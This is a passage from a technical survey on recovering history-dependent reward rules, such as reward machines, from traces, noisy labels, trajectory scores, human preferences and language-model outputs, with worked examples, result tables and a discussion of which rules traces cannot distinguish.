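The walk above has seven steps, so with two nodes the programme has 28 of these variables. The machine must be in the second node before the rewarded step and in the first node before the other two office visits. This takes at least two triggers, one to enter the second node and one to leave it. Six solutions have exactly two. In four of them, the trigger for entering the second node is either entering or leaving the coffee cell, and the trigger for returning to the first is either entering or leaving the office. In the other two, the machine switches node either every time the agent enters the office or every time the agent leaves it, so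 it rewards every second visit. The unrewarded trace n, O, n, O rules out both.

To save time in their experiments, Hyde and Santos did not allow the machine to return to a node once it had left. The walk above then needs three nodes, for "no coffee yet", "coffee in hand" and "coffee delivered". Any finite record still fits some machine of this kind, but each further change between rewarded and unrewarded office visits adds a node. A courier with a long record would get a long chain of nodes instead of the two-node loop. The restriction did no harm in the paper's tasks, which never return to an earlier stage.

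### Rewards as memory

Past rewards can help to explain later ones. If a step earns different rewards on two occasions, the last two constraints force the machine to be in a different node each time. The machine can stay in separate nodes afterwards, and that difference can explain a later conflict between rewards.

Hyde and Santos tested this in Breakfastworld, a small simulated kitchen. In the simpler of two tasks, the agent cooks, eats and leaves. The first turn of cooking carries a penalty of 0.1, and a second turn adds a penalty of 0.3. Eating then gives a reward of 2 if the agent cooked twice and 1 if it cooked once, and leaving gives the total again. The different cooking penalties already distinguish the two cases before the agent eats. The harder task adds washing up, which carries a larger penalty after two turns of cooking than after one.

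For comparison, the researchers made versions of both tasks that pay nothing until the agent leaves. The table gives averages over ten trials:

| Task | When rewards arrive | Conflicting traces used | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, eat, leave | at every stage | 6.2 | 4.4 s |
| Cook, eat, leave | only on leaving | 22.4 | 1,102.9 s |
| Cook, eat, wash, leave | at every stage | 10.8 | 153.8 s |
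| Cook, eat, wash, leave | only on leaving | – | no stable solution in 100,000 s |

The times varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, but the gap is too wide for this variation to explain. The experiment directly shows only that intermediate rewards make the inference much easier. Hyde and Santos present the result as an advantage of reward machines over automata that only accept or reject, but they ran the same method on both versions and did not run an automaton learner on either.

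### The office tasks

In the office grid, the agent learned while acting, much as in JIRP, and solved the programme again after each trace that produced a conflict. The researchers hid the labels and the true machine from it. Over ten trials, the averages were as follows:

| Task | Conflicting traces used | Total solving time | Nodes inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 4 | 0.1 s | 2 |
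| Mail to the office | 8 | 0.6 s | 2 |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 39 | 4,200 s | 3.2 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 44 | 12,000 s | 4 |

The agent learned to act optimally in all four tasks. In the third, it could collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and in some trials it settled on one order before discovering the other. In those trials, the machine had fewer nodes and described only part of the rule, but the agent still earned the full reward.

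The coffee task had the opposite problem. The shortest route to the office passes the coffee machine, so an agent without memory could do well without ever producing a conflict. The researchers had to make the agent act at random 20% of the time instead of 10% until the first conflict appeared.

Hyde and Santos also gave the inferred nodes to a deep Q-network and compared it with recurrent networks that had to learn what to remember. On every task, the network with the nodes learned at least as fast as any of the recurrent networks. The comparison leaves out the time spent inferring the machine, which was more than three hours for the last task. The method needs discrete states and actions and noise-free rewards.

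### Inferring labels and machine from behaviour alone

Shehab and colleagues (2026) use neither recorded rewards nor labels. Histories now consist of visited states, so a negative example is a pair of state histories. The rest of the setting is the same as before.

The SAT problem needs one new family of variables. L(p, k) is true if state k has label p, and exactly one such variable must be true for each state. As before, the matrix B_p shows where label p takes the machine from each node. The effect of entering state k is then

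M_k = (B₁ ∧ L(1, k)) ∨ ⋯ ∨ (B_m ∧ L(m, k))

For each state k, only one L(p, k) is true, so M_k is the matrix of the label the solver gives to k. Multiplying these matrices along a history shows which node the machine reaches, and every negative example requires its two histories to reach different nodes. The solver chooses the labels and the transitions together. The earlier depth theorem still holds with the same bound, |S| · u_max².

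An observer can use fewer labels by adding nodes. The coffee machine needs three labels, because C, O and n each affect it differently. If the solver is limited to two, it can give the coffee cell and the middle cell the same label, which leads to the three-node step counter from the earlier example of a missing label. The search minimises the number of nodes, not labels, so it selects the coffee machine when three labels are available.

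The inferred labels have no meaning, since the solver only sorts the states into groups. If it puts the coffee cell in group 2, the observer still has to look at the cell to learn that it contains coffee. Swapping the names of two groups, or of two nodes, also leaves the behaviour unchanged. The researchers fix the first node and the label of the first state, which removes some of this duplication. With four nodes and four labels, 3! × 3! = 36 versions of the same solution remain.

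The tests used the earlier patrol of four rooms and a pick-and-drop task on a grid of the same size. In pick-and-drop, the robot has to visit a pickup cell and a drop-off cell in turn while avoiding four dangerous cells. Using every history of up to nine states, the method recovered the correct labels and machine in both tasks. It returned 12 solutions for pick-and-drop and 36 for the patrol, all differing from the true answer only in naming. A version of the patrol with irregular rooms gave the same result.

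The count of 36 implies that the solver could use exactly four labels, the true number. With a fifth label, it could also have split a room into two groups that have the same effect on the machine. An observer who didn't know the number of relevant events would get many such solutions. They would all predict the same behaviour, but the search would count them as different and continue.

### Choosing which histories to ask about

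The number of histories grows fast with their length, so Shehab and colleagues start with all the short ones and then choose which longer ones to ask about.

After solving the SAT problem for short histories, the algorithm takes a sample of the candidates that fit. For each candidate, it searches at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and that the candidate sends to the same node. It then checks whether each of the other candidates in the sample sends the two histories to the same node or to different nodes. The pair's score is the smaller of the two counts, so it is highest when the candidates split evenly.

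The algorithm queries the expert's behaviour after the histories in the 250 highest-scoring pairs. Each pair that proves to be a negative example eliminates every candidate that maps both histories to the same node. The algorithm adds these examples to the existing SAT problem, moves on to histories one step longer, and stops when the remaining candidates differ only in names.

In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions fitted the histories of up to six states. Only 36 are versions of the true one, so the search had to reduce the number by a factor of 32. In principle, five negative examples would be enough if each halved the candidates. The table compares the active search with one that collects every history:

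| | Every history | Active choice |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 states | 13 states |
| Histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the examples | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the SAT solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active search used about 170 times less memory and half the time. Nearly all of its solver time, 2,350 seconds, went on the first problem with histories of up to six states.

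However, most of the exhaustive search's 24.76 GB of memory held examples that the solver never used. The researchers gave the solver only a random 5,000 negative examples for each final cell, or at most 80,000 for the whole grid.

A better test of active choice is to compare it with choosing pairs at random. With active choice, 96.6% of 30 trials had reached the true solution by depth 13 when each sample had 200 candidates, and 83.3% had when each had 100. Random pairs left an average of 378 solutions at that depth. In the pick-and-drop task, the search started from histories of only three states, and more than 150,000 solutions fitted them. With 100 candidates in each sample, active choice found the true solution by depth 12 in all 15 trials, while random pairs had still ruled out nothing useful at depth 20.

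These tests assume that the observer can look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. With a real expert, someone would have to make the chosen history happen many times. If each of its 13 steps had an even chance of occurring, the whole history would occur about once in 8,000 attempts. The observer would need dozens of occurrences of each history in the pair to estimate the expert's behaviour. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the policy from recorded behaviour, as they did when the labels were known, but they have not yet tested this with unknown labels.

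### Detectors that make mistakes

An observer may have a detector for the relevant events that sometimes mislabels them. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) show that a single wrong label can mean that no reward machine fits the traces.

In one example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without touching an obstacle. The detector wrongly reports an obstacle in an empty cell beside the office. One route from the coffee machine passes through that cell and earns 1. Another passes through a real obstacle and earns 0. Both routes can produce the label sequence "coffee, nothing, obstacle, office", so no machine can give each route its correct reward. Other mistakes are harmless. If the agent may bring either coffee or water, the detector can confuse the two and a correct machine still exists.

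Their method extends JIRP with a running belief about which events are true in which cells. Suppose that the detector reports an event with probability q₁ when it is true and q₀ when it is false. If the agent's belief was b, a positive report changes it to

b′ = b q₁ / ( b q₁ + (1 − b) q₀ )

For example, if a detector has q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.2 and an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that a cell has a coffee machine, one positive report raises that belief to 0.80 and a second raises it to 0.94. The algorithm treats an event as true when the belief is at least 0.5. If the beliefs have changed enough since the last inference, the algorithm discards its counterexamples and the machine it inferred, then starts again, because it labelled the old traces using outdated beliefs.

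Verginis and colleagues tested this on 75 house floor plans, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. With updated beliefs, the algorithm inferred a suitable machine on every plan, and the median run reached the full reward after 40,000 to 49,000 training steps. Without updates, inference took unreasonably long on 12 plans, which the researchers removed, and the median on the remaining 63 was 189,900 steps.

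The quality of the detector made little difference. In an office task, the median run needed 776,000 steps with either a perfect detector or one that was always wrong. The algorithm knew each detector's error rates, so a detector that was always wrong was as informative as a perfect one. The experiments don't show what happens when the agent misjudges its detector's error rates.

The method also assumes that events stay in the same place, so that errors average out over repeated observations of a cell. A coffee trolley that moves around the building would break this assumption. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* instead treats each reading as separate evidence about that step alone, and a single reading can be weak evidence. Suppose a sensor is right 95% of the time, whether or not the event occurs, and the event occurs on 1% of steps. After a positive reading, the probability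 that the event occurred is only 16%.

The method, Prob-IRM, therefore lets the machine leave some traces unexplained. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for short logical rules that account for a set of examples, in this case the traces. A machine's score is the length of its rules plus a penalty for each trace it fails to explain, and lower scores are better. Uncertain traces carry smaller penalties. If explaining an uncertain trace would add four terms to the rules but its penalty is only 2, the search leaves it unexplained.

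Prob-IRM still relies on the agent always knowing for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. A faulty sensor can therefore corrupt only the events in a trace.

In grid tasks such as fetching coffee and mail, agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, even though some of the learned machines were imperfect. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* extends the method with neural-network policies, so it also works with continuous states. The paper reports that the extended method performed about as well as handcrafted machines and better than recurrent networks. These comparisons measure the agents' performance, which is only indirect evidence that the inferred rule is correct.

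### Events and machines proposed by learned models

The exact methods still work only in small discrete worlds. Hyde and Santos's solver took over three hours on a four-node task in an office grid, and Shehab and colleagues' joint inference has been shown to work only on 16 cells. Verginis and colleagues found that inferring a machine with more than seven nodes took unreasonably long. None of these methods can start from camera images, where almost every state is new.

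A learned model can narrow the search by proposing the events. In some of the floor-plan experiments, Verginis and colleagues used a neural network, trained on 3,000 other floor plans, to predict each room's type from its size, position and number of neighbouring rooms. The network supplied probabilities for the labels, and the algorithm still inferred the machine from rewards.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, go further and have a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) write the whole machine. They mostly use GPT-4o. Given a plain-language description of the task and an image of the environment, the model writes the nodes and transitions, a Python function to detect each event, and a short instruction for each node, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can correct it.

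A reinforcement learner then receives the machine's rewards as well as the environment's. It also receives a numerical encoding of the current node's instruction, so it can reuse what it learned about picking up a blue key when another task requires a red one.

The researchers tested this in several kinds of simulated environment, with three runs per result. In three hard grid puzzles with keys and doors, the agent with the generated machine earned nearly the full reward, while the competing methods, including a language model acting directly in the environment, made no progress. In a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, the agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. The generated machines also raised success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks.

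The machines helped the agents learn, but an imperfect machine can also do that. To check correctness more directly, the researchers had various open models write machines for 1,000 grid tasks and asked another language model to judge them. Larger models more reliably produced correct machines and correct code for detecting the events. The judge and one of the best performers were both Qwen models, so the ranking may be biased. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine than the code, so a model can get a task's stages right and still fail to detect them in the environment.

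ARM-FM builds its machine from a task description and the model's assumptions about such tasks, not from traces, so the actual reward may differ. "Bring coffee to the office" leaves open whether a second visit with the same coffee earns anything. A model would have to guess, whereas the trace n, O, n, C, n, O, n, O settles it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2025 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which combines foundation models with classic algorithms for learning automata and requires expert demonstrations.

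Recorded rewards could expose a wrong guess about the rule, because the reward machine would predict a reward the agent didn't receive or miss one it did. A missing event is harder to repair. If the model never writes a detector for the coffee machine, changing the transitions can't make the reward depend on visiting it. The observer would have to look for the trigger in the raw states.

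## Rewards and preferences given to whole trajectories

A neural network with memory can search raw states for the events that trigger a reward, so the observer doesn't have to name those events first. The network doesn't need a reward for every step. A person can score a whole trajectory or choose the better of two, and the network then has to infer which part of the behaviour led to that score or choice.

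### What a verdict on a whole walk can separate

Suppose a judge scores each walk in the corridor by the number of coffees delivered. The walk n, C, n, O, n scores 1 and the walk n, O, n, C, n scores 0. These walks contain the same four steps in a different order, so a model that adds up fixed rewards for cells or steps must give both the same total, and its best prediction for each is 0.5.

The same thing happens with comparisons. Most methods that learn from them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a reward model gives two walks σ⁰ and σ¹ the totals G₀ and G₁, the judge prefers σ¹ with probability

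P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = exp(G₁) / ( exp(G₀) + exp(G₁) )

A model without memory gives both walks the same total reward, so it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred, even if the judge has chosen the coffee delivery a thousand times in a row. A model with memory can reward reaching the office only after a visit to the coffee machine. If the reward for a delivery is 1, the model gives the first walk a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is 5, more than 99%. The size of the reward here reflects how consistently the judge chooses, not how much they value coffee.

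Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the score of a trajectory as

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The hidden state h holds what the judge remembers, and δ updates it after every step. A reward machine is the special case in which h takes finitely many values and δ is a table. Since the reward depends on h after the update, the coffee task needs three values here: no coffee, coffee in hand, and just delivered.

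The hidden state can also describe the person giving the scores instead of the task. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and their mood may affect how they see what comes next. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent that learns from people's scores should cater to such biases, but do not answer the question.

A score for a whole trajectory doesn't determine the reward at each step. If all trajectories have the same length, a model with enough memory could count the deliveries and give the reward for all of them at the last step, and it would match every score. Scores for unfinished trajectories would determine the reward at each step, because that reward is the score after the step minus the score before it.

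### Recovering step rewards from scores

Early and colleagues treat the task as multiple-instance learning, in which a learner sees labels for bags of items but not for the items themselves. Each trajectory is a bag and each step is an item. They compared four networks. One has no memory and adds up independent step rewards. The other three contain an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a vector of numbers from step to step:

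- An existing design reads the whole trajectory and predicts only its total. The researchers obtained step rewards from it by subtracting the total it predicted before each step from the total it predicted after.
- A second design predicts a reward at every step from its memory and adds these up, so training adjusts the step rewards directly.
- A third design also passes the current step straight to the output, so the memory only has to store the past.

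In four of the five test tasks, an agent moved around a square and earned rewards in a treasure zone, but the networks saw only its position and action. The reward might depend on the time, a zone that moved, whether the agent had collected a key, or how long it had spent charging. In the fifth task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 time steps, then take off and hover.

The key task closely resembles the version of the coffee task in which coffee never runs out. The agent keeps the key and earns 1 for every step in the treasure zone. The table gives the mean squared errors on this task, averaged over ten repeats:

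| Network | Error in total score | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step passed to the output | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicts only the total predicted the judge's scores most accurately, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network without memory. Predicting a trajectory's score accurately therefore doesn't show that a model has identified what in the trajectory earned it.

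The researchers then trained agents on the inferred step rewards and let them see the network's memory. The third design produced the best agents. They performed almost as well as agents that had the true reward and hidden state, and outperformed them on the timer and spacecraft tasks. On the spacecraft task, only agents trained with the third design reliably learned to hover.

The test conditions were favourable: a program computed every score from the true rule, and each of the four simpler tasks used 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps. For the key task, the researchers generated random trajectories and kept a selection in which half reached the treasure with the key. An observer who didn't know the rule couldn't have made that selection. The accuracy figures for the spacecraft cover only the better half of the trained networks, which the researchers picked by comparing them with the true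 step rewards. However, the method was robust to wrong scores. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the third design did as badly as the memoryless network did with correct scores.

Early and colleagues limited the networks' memory to two numbers and plotted them to see what the networks stored. On the key task, the third design's memory formed separate groups for "key" and "no key". It also separated trajectories by horizontal position, which reflected where the agent had started and had no bearing on the reward. On hand-designed walks, the memory jumped when the agent collected the key and again when the agent entered the treasure zone. A two-node machine would change node only when the agent collected the key.

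The plots confirm that the network tracked the key. But the researchers coloured the points using the true rule, and they knew in advance that two numbers were enough. An observer without the rule would have seen several clusters and had to guess what each one meant.

### Comparisons and importance weights

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, worked with real people's comparisons, though the people were the researchers themselves. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each step it outputs a reward r̂ₜ, which depends on the segment up to that step, and an importance weight wₜ, which depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1, and the total that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

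G = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

The researchers watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each. They judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset, which took at most two hours. They also tested a scripted judge, which always prefers the clip with the higher sum of the benchmark's own memoryless rewards. The table shows the average scores of agents trained on the inferred rewards, and of agents trained on the benchmark's reward for comparison:

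| Task and judge | Benchmark reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze, scripted | 58.8 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Running, human | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Running, scripted | 84.4 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm, human | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human judges, the transformer did best on average in all three groups. It also scored nearly twice as high as the memoryless model in the maze with the scripted judge, whose preferences don't depend on history. Much of its advantage there must come from something other than history-dependent preferences. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history lets the model produce a reward that is easier to learn from. The results with human judges therefore don't establish that human preferences depend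 on history.

The agents had no memory in these experiments. The coffee task needs memory because an agent that always makes the same move in the corridor's middle cell never delivers more than one coffee. The scores show that these benchmark tasks don't need that kind of memory. When the researchers added the previous step's reward to the agent's input, the average in the maze fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They attribute the drop to a training algorithm tuned for memoryless agents.

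A better test of memory required a one-legged robot to do two backflips in each jump, so the reward had to reflect the number of rotations so far. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned to do this from the transformer's reward but not from a memoryless one.

The importance weights are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues plot them for one successful and one failed clip from the maze, and show more examples on video. The weights rise when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over, which a person would plausibly notice. The plots suggest that these moments affected the verdict, but selected clips can't establish that. To test it, an observer would have to change the highlighted moment and ask the judge again.

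A more serious problem is that the weights, rather than r̂, can capture the dependence on history. Suppose the model sets r̂ to 5 for every office visit and 0 for everything else, and puts nearly all the weight on the office visit if coffee came first and almost none otherwise. It then predicts the judge's choice between the two coffee walks with more than 99% confidence. But Kim and colleagues train the agent on r̂ without the weights, so this agent would earn 5 for visiting the office without getting coffee first. Nothing suggests that this happened with the robots, but a good fit to the comparisons wouldn't rule it out.

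### Later models of preference

Several later methods keep the transformer but change other parts of the design. *PrefMMT* (2024) processes states and actions separately before combining them. When it trains an agent, it computes each reward from a sliding window of recent steps, as Preference Transformer does. Preference Transformer's window is 100 steps long, so coffee fetched 101 steps ago can't affect the reward.

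*PrefMoE* (2026) questions the assumption that all the comparisons come from one consistent judge. If one judge wants coffee before mail and another wants mail before coffee, a single reward model fitted to both judges' comparisons may reward both orders equally. PrefMoE instead contains several sub-models, intended to capture different people's criteria.

Other work focuses on which steps mattered. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) estimates each state's importance from the attention of a network that predicts how the environment will change. This could mislead an observer in the corridor with the shut door, where pressing the button greatly affects what happens next but does not affect the reward. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to weight the steps, but its step rewards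 depend only on the current state and action. If the weights also depend only on the current step, the two coffee walks tie again.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) instead infers an explicit machine. Its algorithm, REMAP, asks a teacher which of two label sequences is better and whether a proposed machine is correct. It can return a reward machine, and the paper applies it to the office and crafting worlds used in earlier tests. This is the clearest case of recovering a history-dependent specification from preferences. But REMAP needs the labels and, like L*, a teacher who can find mistakes in a complete machine.

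### One outcome for a long run of actions

Developers who train language models as agents face a similar shortage of feedback. An agent may search the web, edit files and run programs for dozens of turns before it receives a single reward for success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of dividing such a reward among the steps. In one reported set-up for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

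A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the agent attempt the same task several times. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit, equal to the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, every token in it gets a credit of 0.75, including those in pointless detours, and every token in the failed attempts gets −0.25.

More precise methods estimate how much each step changed the chance of success. VinePPO, one of the methods Zhang covers, does this by returning to an intermediate point, sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. In the corridor, suppose an agent moves at random for four steps and succeeds if it delivers coffee. For the successful walk n, C, n, O, n, the estimates would approach these values:

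| Walk so far | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| n | 19% | |
| n, C | 38% | +19 points |
| n, C, n | 50% | +12 points |
| n, C, n, O | 100% | +50 points |
| n, C, n, O, n | 100% | 0 |

The reward machine gives no reward for fetching coffee, but that step gets a credit of 19 points because it makes success more likely. The credits also depend on who continues the walk. A flawless courier has a 100% chance of success from the start, so every correct step gets zero credit. Another method, SCAR, uses the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over all the orders in which the parts could join. If the two parts are fetching the coffee and visiting the office, each gets half the credit. The same reward rule produces all of these different credits, so they can't be treated as the rule itself.

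In many of these tasks the reward is delayed but doesn't depend on history in the sense used here. *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, defines the reward as a function of the question and the agent's final answer. The agent's searches affect whether the answer is right, but two agents that give the same answer to the same question get the same reward whatever they searched for. We already know what the reward depends on, so the credit assignment problem is to find which actions led to the answer.

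A worked example in *VETTA* (2026) is closer to the coffee task. In a simulated household, an agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It goes to the desk, picks up the book and switches on the lamp, and the method gives these turns credits of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. The method then adjusts the credit of individual words, such as raising "desklamp" by 0.42. These numbers can help the agent learn, but they don't show whether switching on the lamp before picking up the book would have counted.

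People have written some history-dependent step rewards for language-model agents by hand. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes StepSearch, which rewards an agent for finding relevant documents and penalises redundant queries. Whether a query is redundant depends on the earlier ones. *TRACE* (2026) also adds feedback for each turn, so that an agent can learn from useful progress in a failed attempt. According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), such methods often rely on learned estimators or external judges, which can be wrong.

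Even a perfect record of the text may not show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with an example that can be adapted to a courier who takes the lift on half of all days and the stairs on the rest, and whose deliveries all succeed. The lift might always work, with the courier taking it when the stairs are blocked, or the stairs might always be open, with the courier taking them when the lift is broken. Always taking the lift would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always taking the stairs in the first case and 50 points less often in the second, but the log of trips and outcomes is the same in both. To tell them apart, an observer would have to restore a day and make the courier take the other route. For an agent that uses outside tools, this means restoring the tools and files as well as the text.

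### Inferring a language model's reward from its output

If the reward used to train a language model is unknown, an observer can treat the model's text as demonstrations and apply IRL. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to produce less toxic text, using a reward they had chosen, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's output.

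Their inferred reward is a linear function of the numbers with which the original model represents a piece of text:

R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b

Here h(o) is the model's internal representation of the text o, not a memory of past events as in Early and colleagues' formula. The method chooses w and b so that non-toxic text from the trained model scores higher than toxic text from the original model, with a double penalty for pairs scored in the wrong order.

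The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also used them to train new models. On one test, 5.6% of the smaller model's output was toxic before any such training, 4.2% after training on the original reward and 4.1% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 6.8%, 6.1% and 6.1%.

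An inferred reward can serve the same purpose as the original without being the same reward. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the inferred reward during training, and eight of these classified text about equally well while giving quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible readings of what people prefer, but it is a limitation for an observer who wants to know which reward shaped the model.

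The observer also had to know what to look for. The training pairs were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, much as a labelling function fixes in advance which events can matter. If the original reward had also favoured short answers, this comparison might not have shown it.

The result is a scoring function for finished text rather than a specification of how reward depends on history. Formally, any reward on text can depend on history, because a language model's state is usually defined as all the text so far. But a linear score computed from hundreds of the model's internal numbers doesn't identify the few facts about that history that matter.

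*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a readable rule. A language model writes reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves the code until it fits expert trajectories. The paper reports accurate rewards in simulated robot control, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. Code can contain memory, such as a variable that records whether the agent has fetched the coffee, so this format could express a reward machine. But accurate scores on expert trajectories wouldn't show that the code tracks the right events, because experts seldom make the mistakes that would expose an error in the code.

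None of this work on language models recovers a history-dependent specification. The credit assignment methods produce a number for each step, and Joselowitz and colleagues produce one for each text.

### Neural memory or an explicit machine

Explicit machines appear to need far less data than networks. Five short traces were enough to identify the two-node coffee machine, whereas Early and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories for a two-state rule about a key. But the comparison is unfair to the networks, because the five traces came with three well-chosen labels and a reward for every step, while the networks had coordinates and one score per trajectory. Nobody has reported how few trajectories the networks would have needed. Kim and colleagues used a few hundred comparisons, but they measured how well the resulting agents performed, not whether the model had found the rule.

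Networks have a clear advantage in large environments because they can handle continuous positions and robots with many joints, whereas Shehab and colleagues demonstrate their joint inference of labels and machine only on small grids. This advantage doesn't obviously extend to complicated rules, since Early and colleagues' tasks require remembering at most two numbers, while explicit methods have recovered machines with four or more nodes.

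An explicit machine is much easier to check than an LSTM. The coffee machine has six entries, and an observer who has checked all six knows the reward for every possible walk, however long. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes each node as a record of how far the agent has advanced towards its goal, which a person can compare with the task. An LSTM's memory can drift a little at every step, so a record of the coffee that lasts 100 steps may not last 1,000, and an observer has to test each case. However, checking the machine's entries shows what it rewards only if its labels are accurate. If the "coffee" detector responds to any hot drink, all six entries can look right while the machine gives reward for tea.

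An observer could combine the two by training a network on people's verdicts and using it as the teacher for L*. The network can answer thousands of queries about individual sequences, too many for a human judge, and L* would turn the answers into a machine that a person can read. But the machine would describe the network, so it would reproduce any mistakes the network had made about the judge.

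## What traces cannot settle

More data doesn't correct every mistake. If two rules would have produced the same traces, no one can tell from those traces which rule is the true one, and the rule a method returns depends on its built-in biases. Some of these ties are harmless because the rules differ only in how they are written. In others, the rules differ in ways that would matter as soon as the environment changed.

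### Four kinds of equivalence

Two machines are the same up to renaming if they differ only in the names of their nodes, which don't affect the task. A four-node machine has 3! = 6 such versions if the start node keeps its name, which is why the solver of Shehab and colleagues found six machines for the patrol task.

Two machines can also give equal rewards on every label sequence without being renamings of each other. If we add a third node to the coffee machine, for "no coffee now, but has delivered before", and it responds to every label as u₀ does, the new machine gives the same rewards as the old one. Xu and colleagues call two nodes equivalent if the machine would give the same rewards on all label sequences when started from either. Merging every set of equivalent nodes produces the smallest machine for the rule, which is unique apart from its names. An observer can confirm that the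 two coffee machines agree by running them side by side. They reach only three combinations of nodes, so with three labels there are nine pairs of rewards to compare.

A weaker condition is that the rewards agree on every sequence the environment permits. Suppose one reward machine gives 1 for every delivery, and another gives 1 for most deliveries but 5 if the agent steps directly from the coffee machine into the office. No agent can take that step in the three-cell corridor, so the two machines always give the same rewards there. They would differ if a door connected the two cells. Recorded rewards can, at best, narrow the candidates to machines that agree on every sequence the environment permits. The machine that Xu and colleagues inferred for their car matched the original only in this weaker sense.

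The weakest condition is policy equivalence. Shehab and colleagues define two machines as policy-equivalent in a given environment if the entropy-regularised expert behaves identically under both after every history. The rewards may then differ even on ordinary walks, and so may the transitions. Recall the machine that switches node on every n, which the courier's behaviour could not rule out. With γ = 0.9, it makes the courier behave exactly as before if it gives the following rewards:

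- 0.9 for stepping away from the coffee machine
- −1 for turning straight back to it
- 0 for everything else, including deliveries

This machine has the wrong memory and rewards the wrong act, yet no demonstration in this corridor would count against it.

The active method of Shehab and colleagues keeps searching until all remaining candidates are renamings of one another. They acknowledge that this may be too strict, since the search could stop as soon as the candidates are policy-equivalent, but their method does not yet test for this.

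### Moving the reward to another act

Even if the observer knows the coffee machine's nodes and transitions, behaviour doesn't determine its rewards. The alternative that pays for collecting coffee instead of delivering it is one of a whole family. To construct the family, assign any number Φ(u), called a potential, to each node, and change every reward to

δᵣ′(u, ℓ) = δᵣ(u, ℓ) + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

where u′ is the node that the machine enters on reading ℓ. If a walk takes the machine through the nodes v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

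(γΦ(v₁) − Φ(v₀)) + γ(γΦ(v₂) − Φ(v₁)) + γ²(γΦ(v₃) − Φ(v₂)) + ⋯

The term γΦ(v₁) cancels against −γΦ(v₁) in the next bracket, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(v_T) − Φ(v₀) is left, and γᵀΦ(v_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every possible future from v₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, −Φ(v₀), so the agent has no reason to choose differently. The entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities, so a noisy expert's behaviour, including its mistakes, also stays the same.

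With γ = 0.9, Φ(u₀) = 0 and Φ(u₁) = 1, this produces the alternative that pays for collecting:

| Step | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Any further step with coffee in hand | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Any other step without coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

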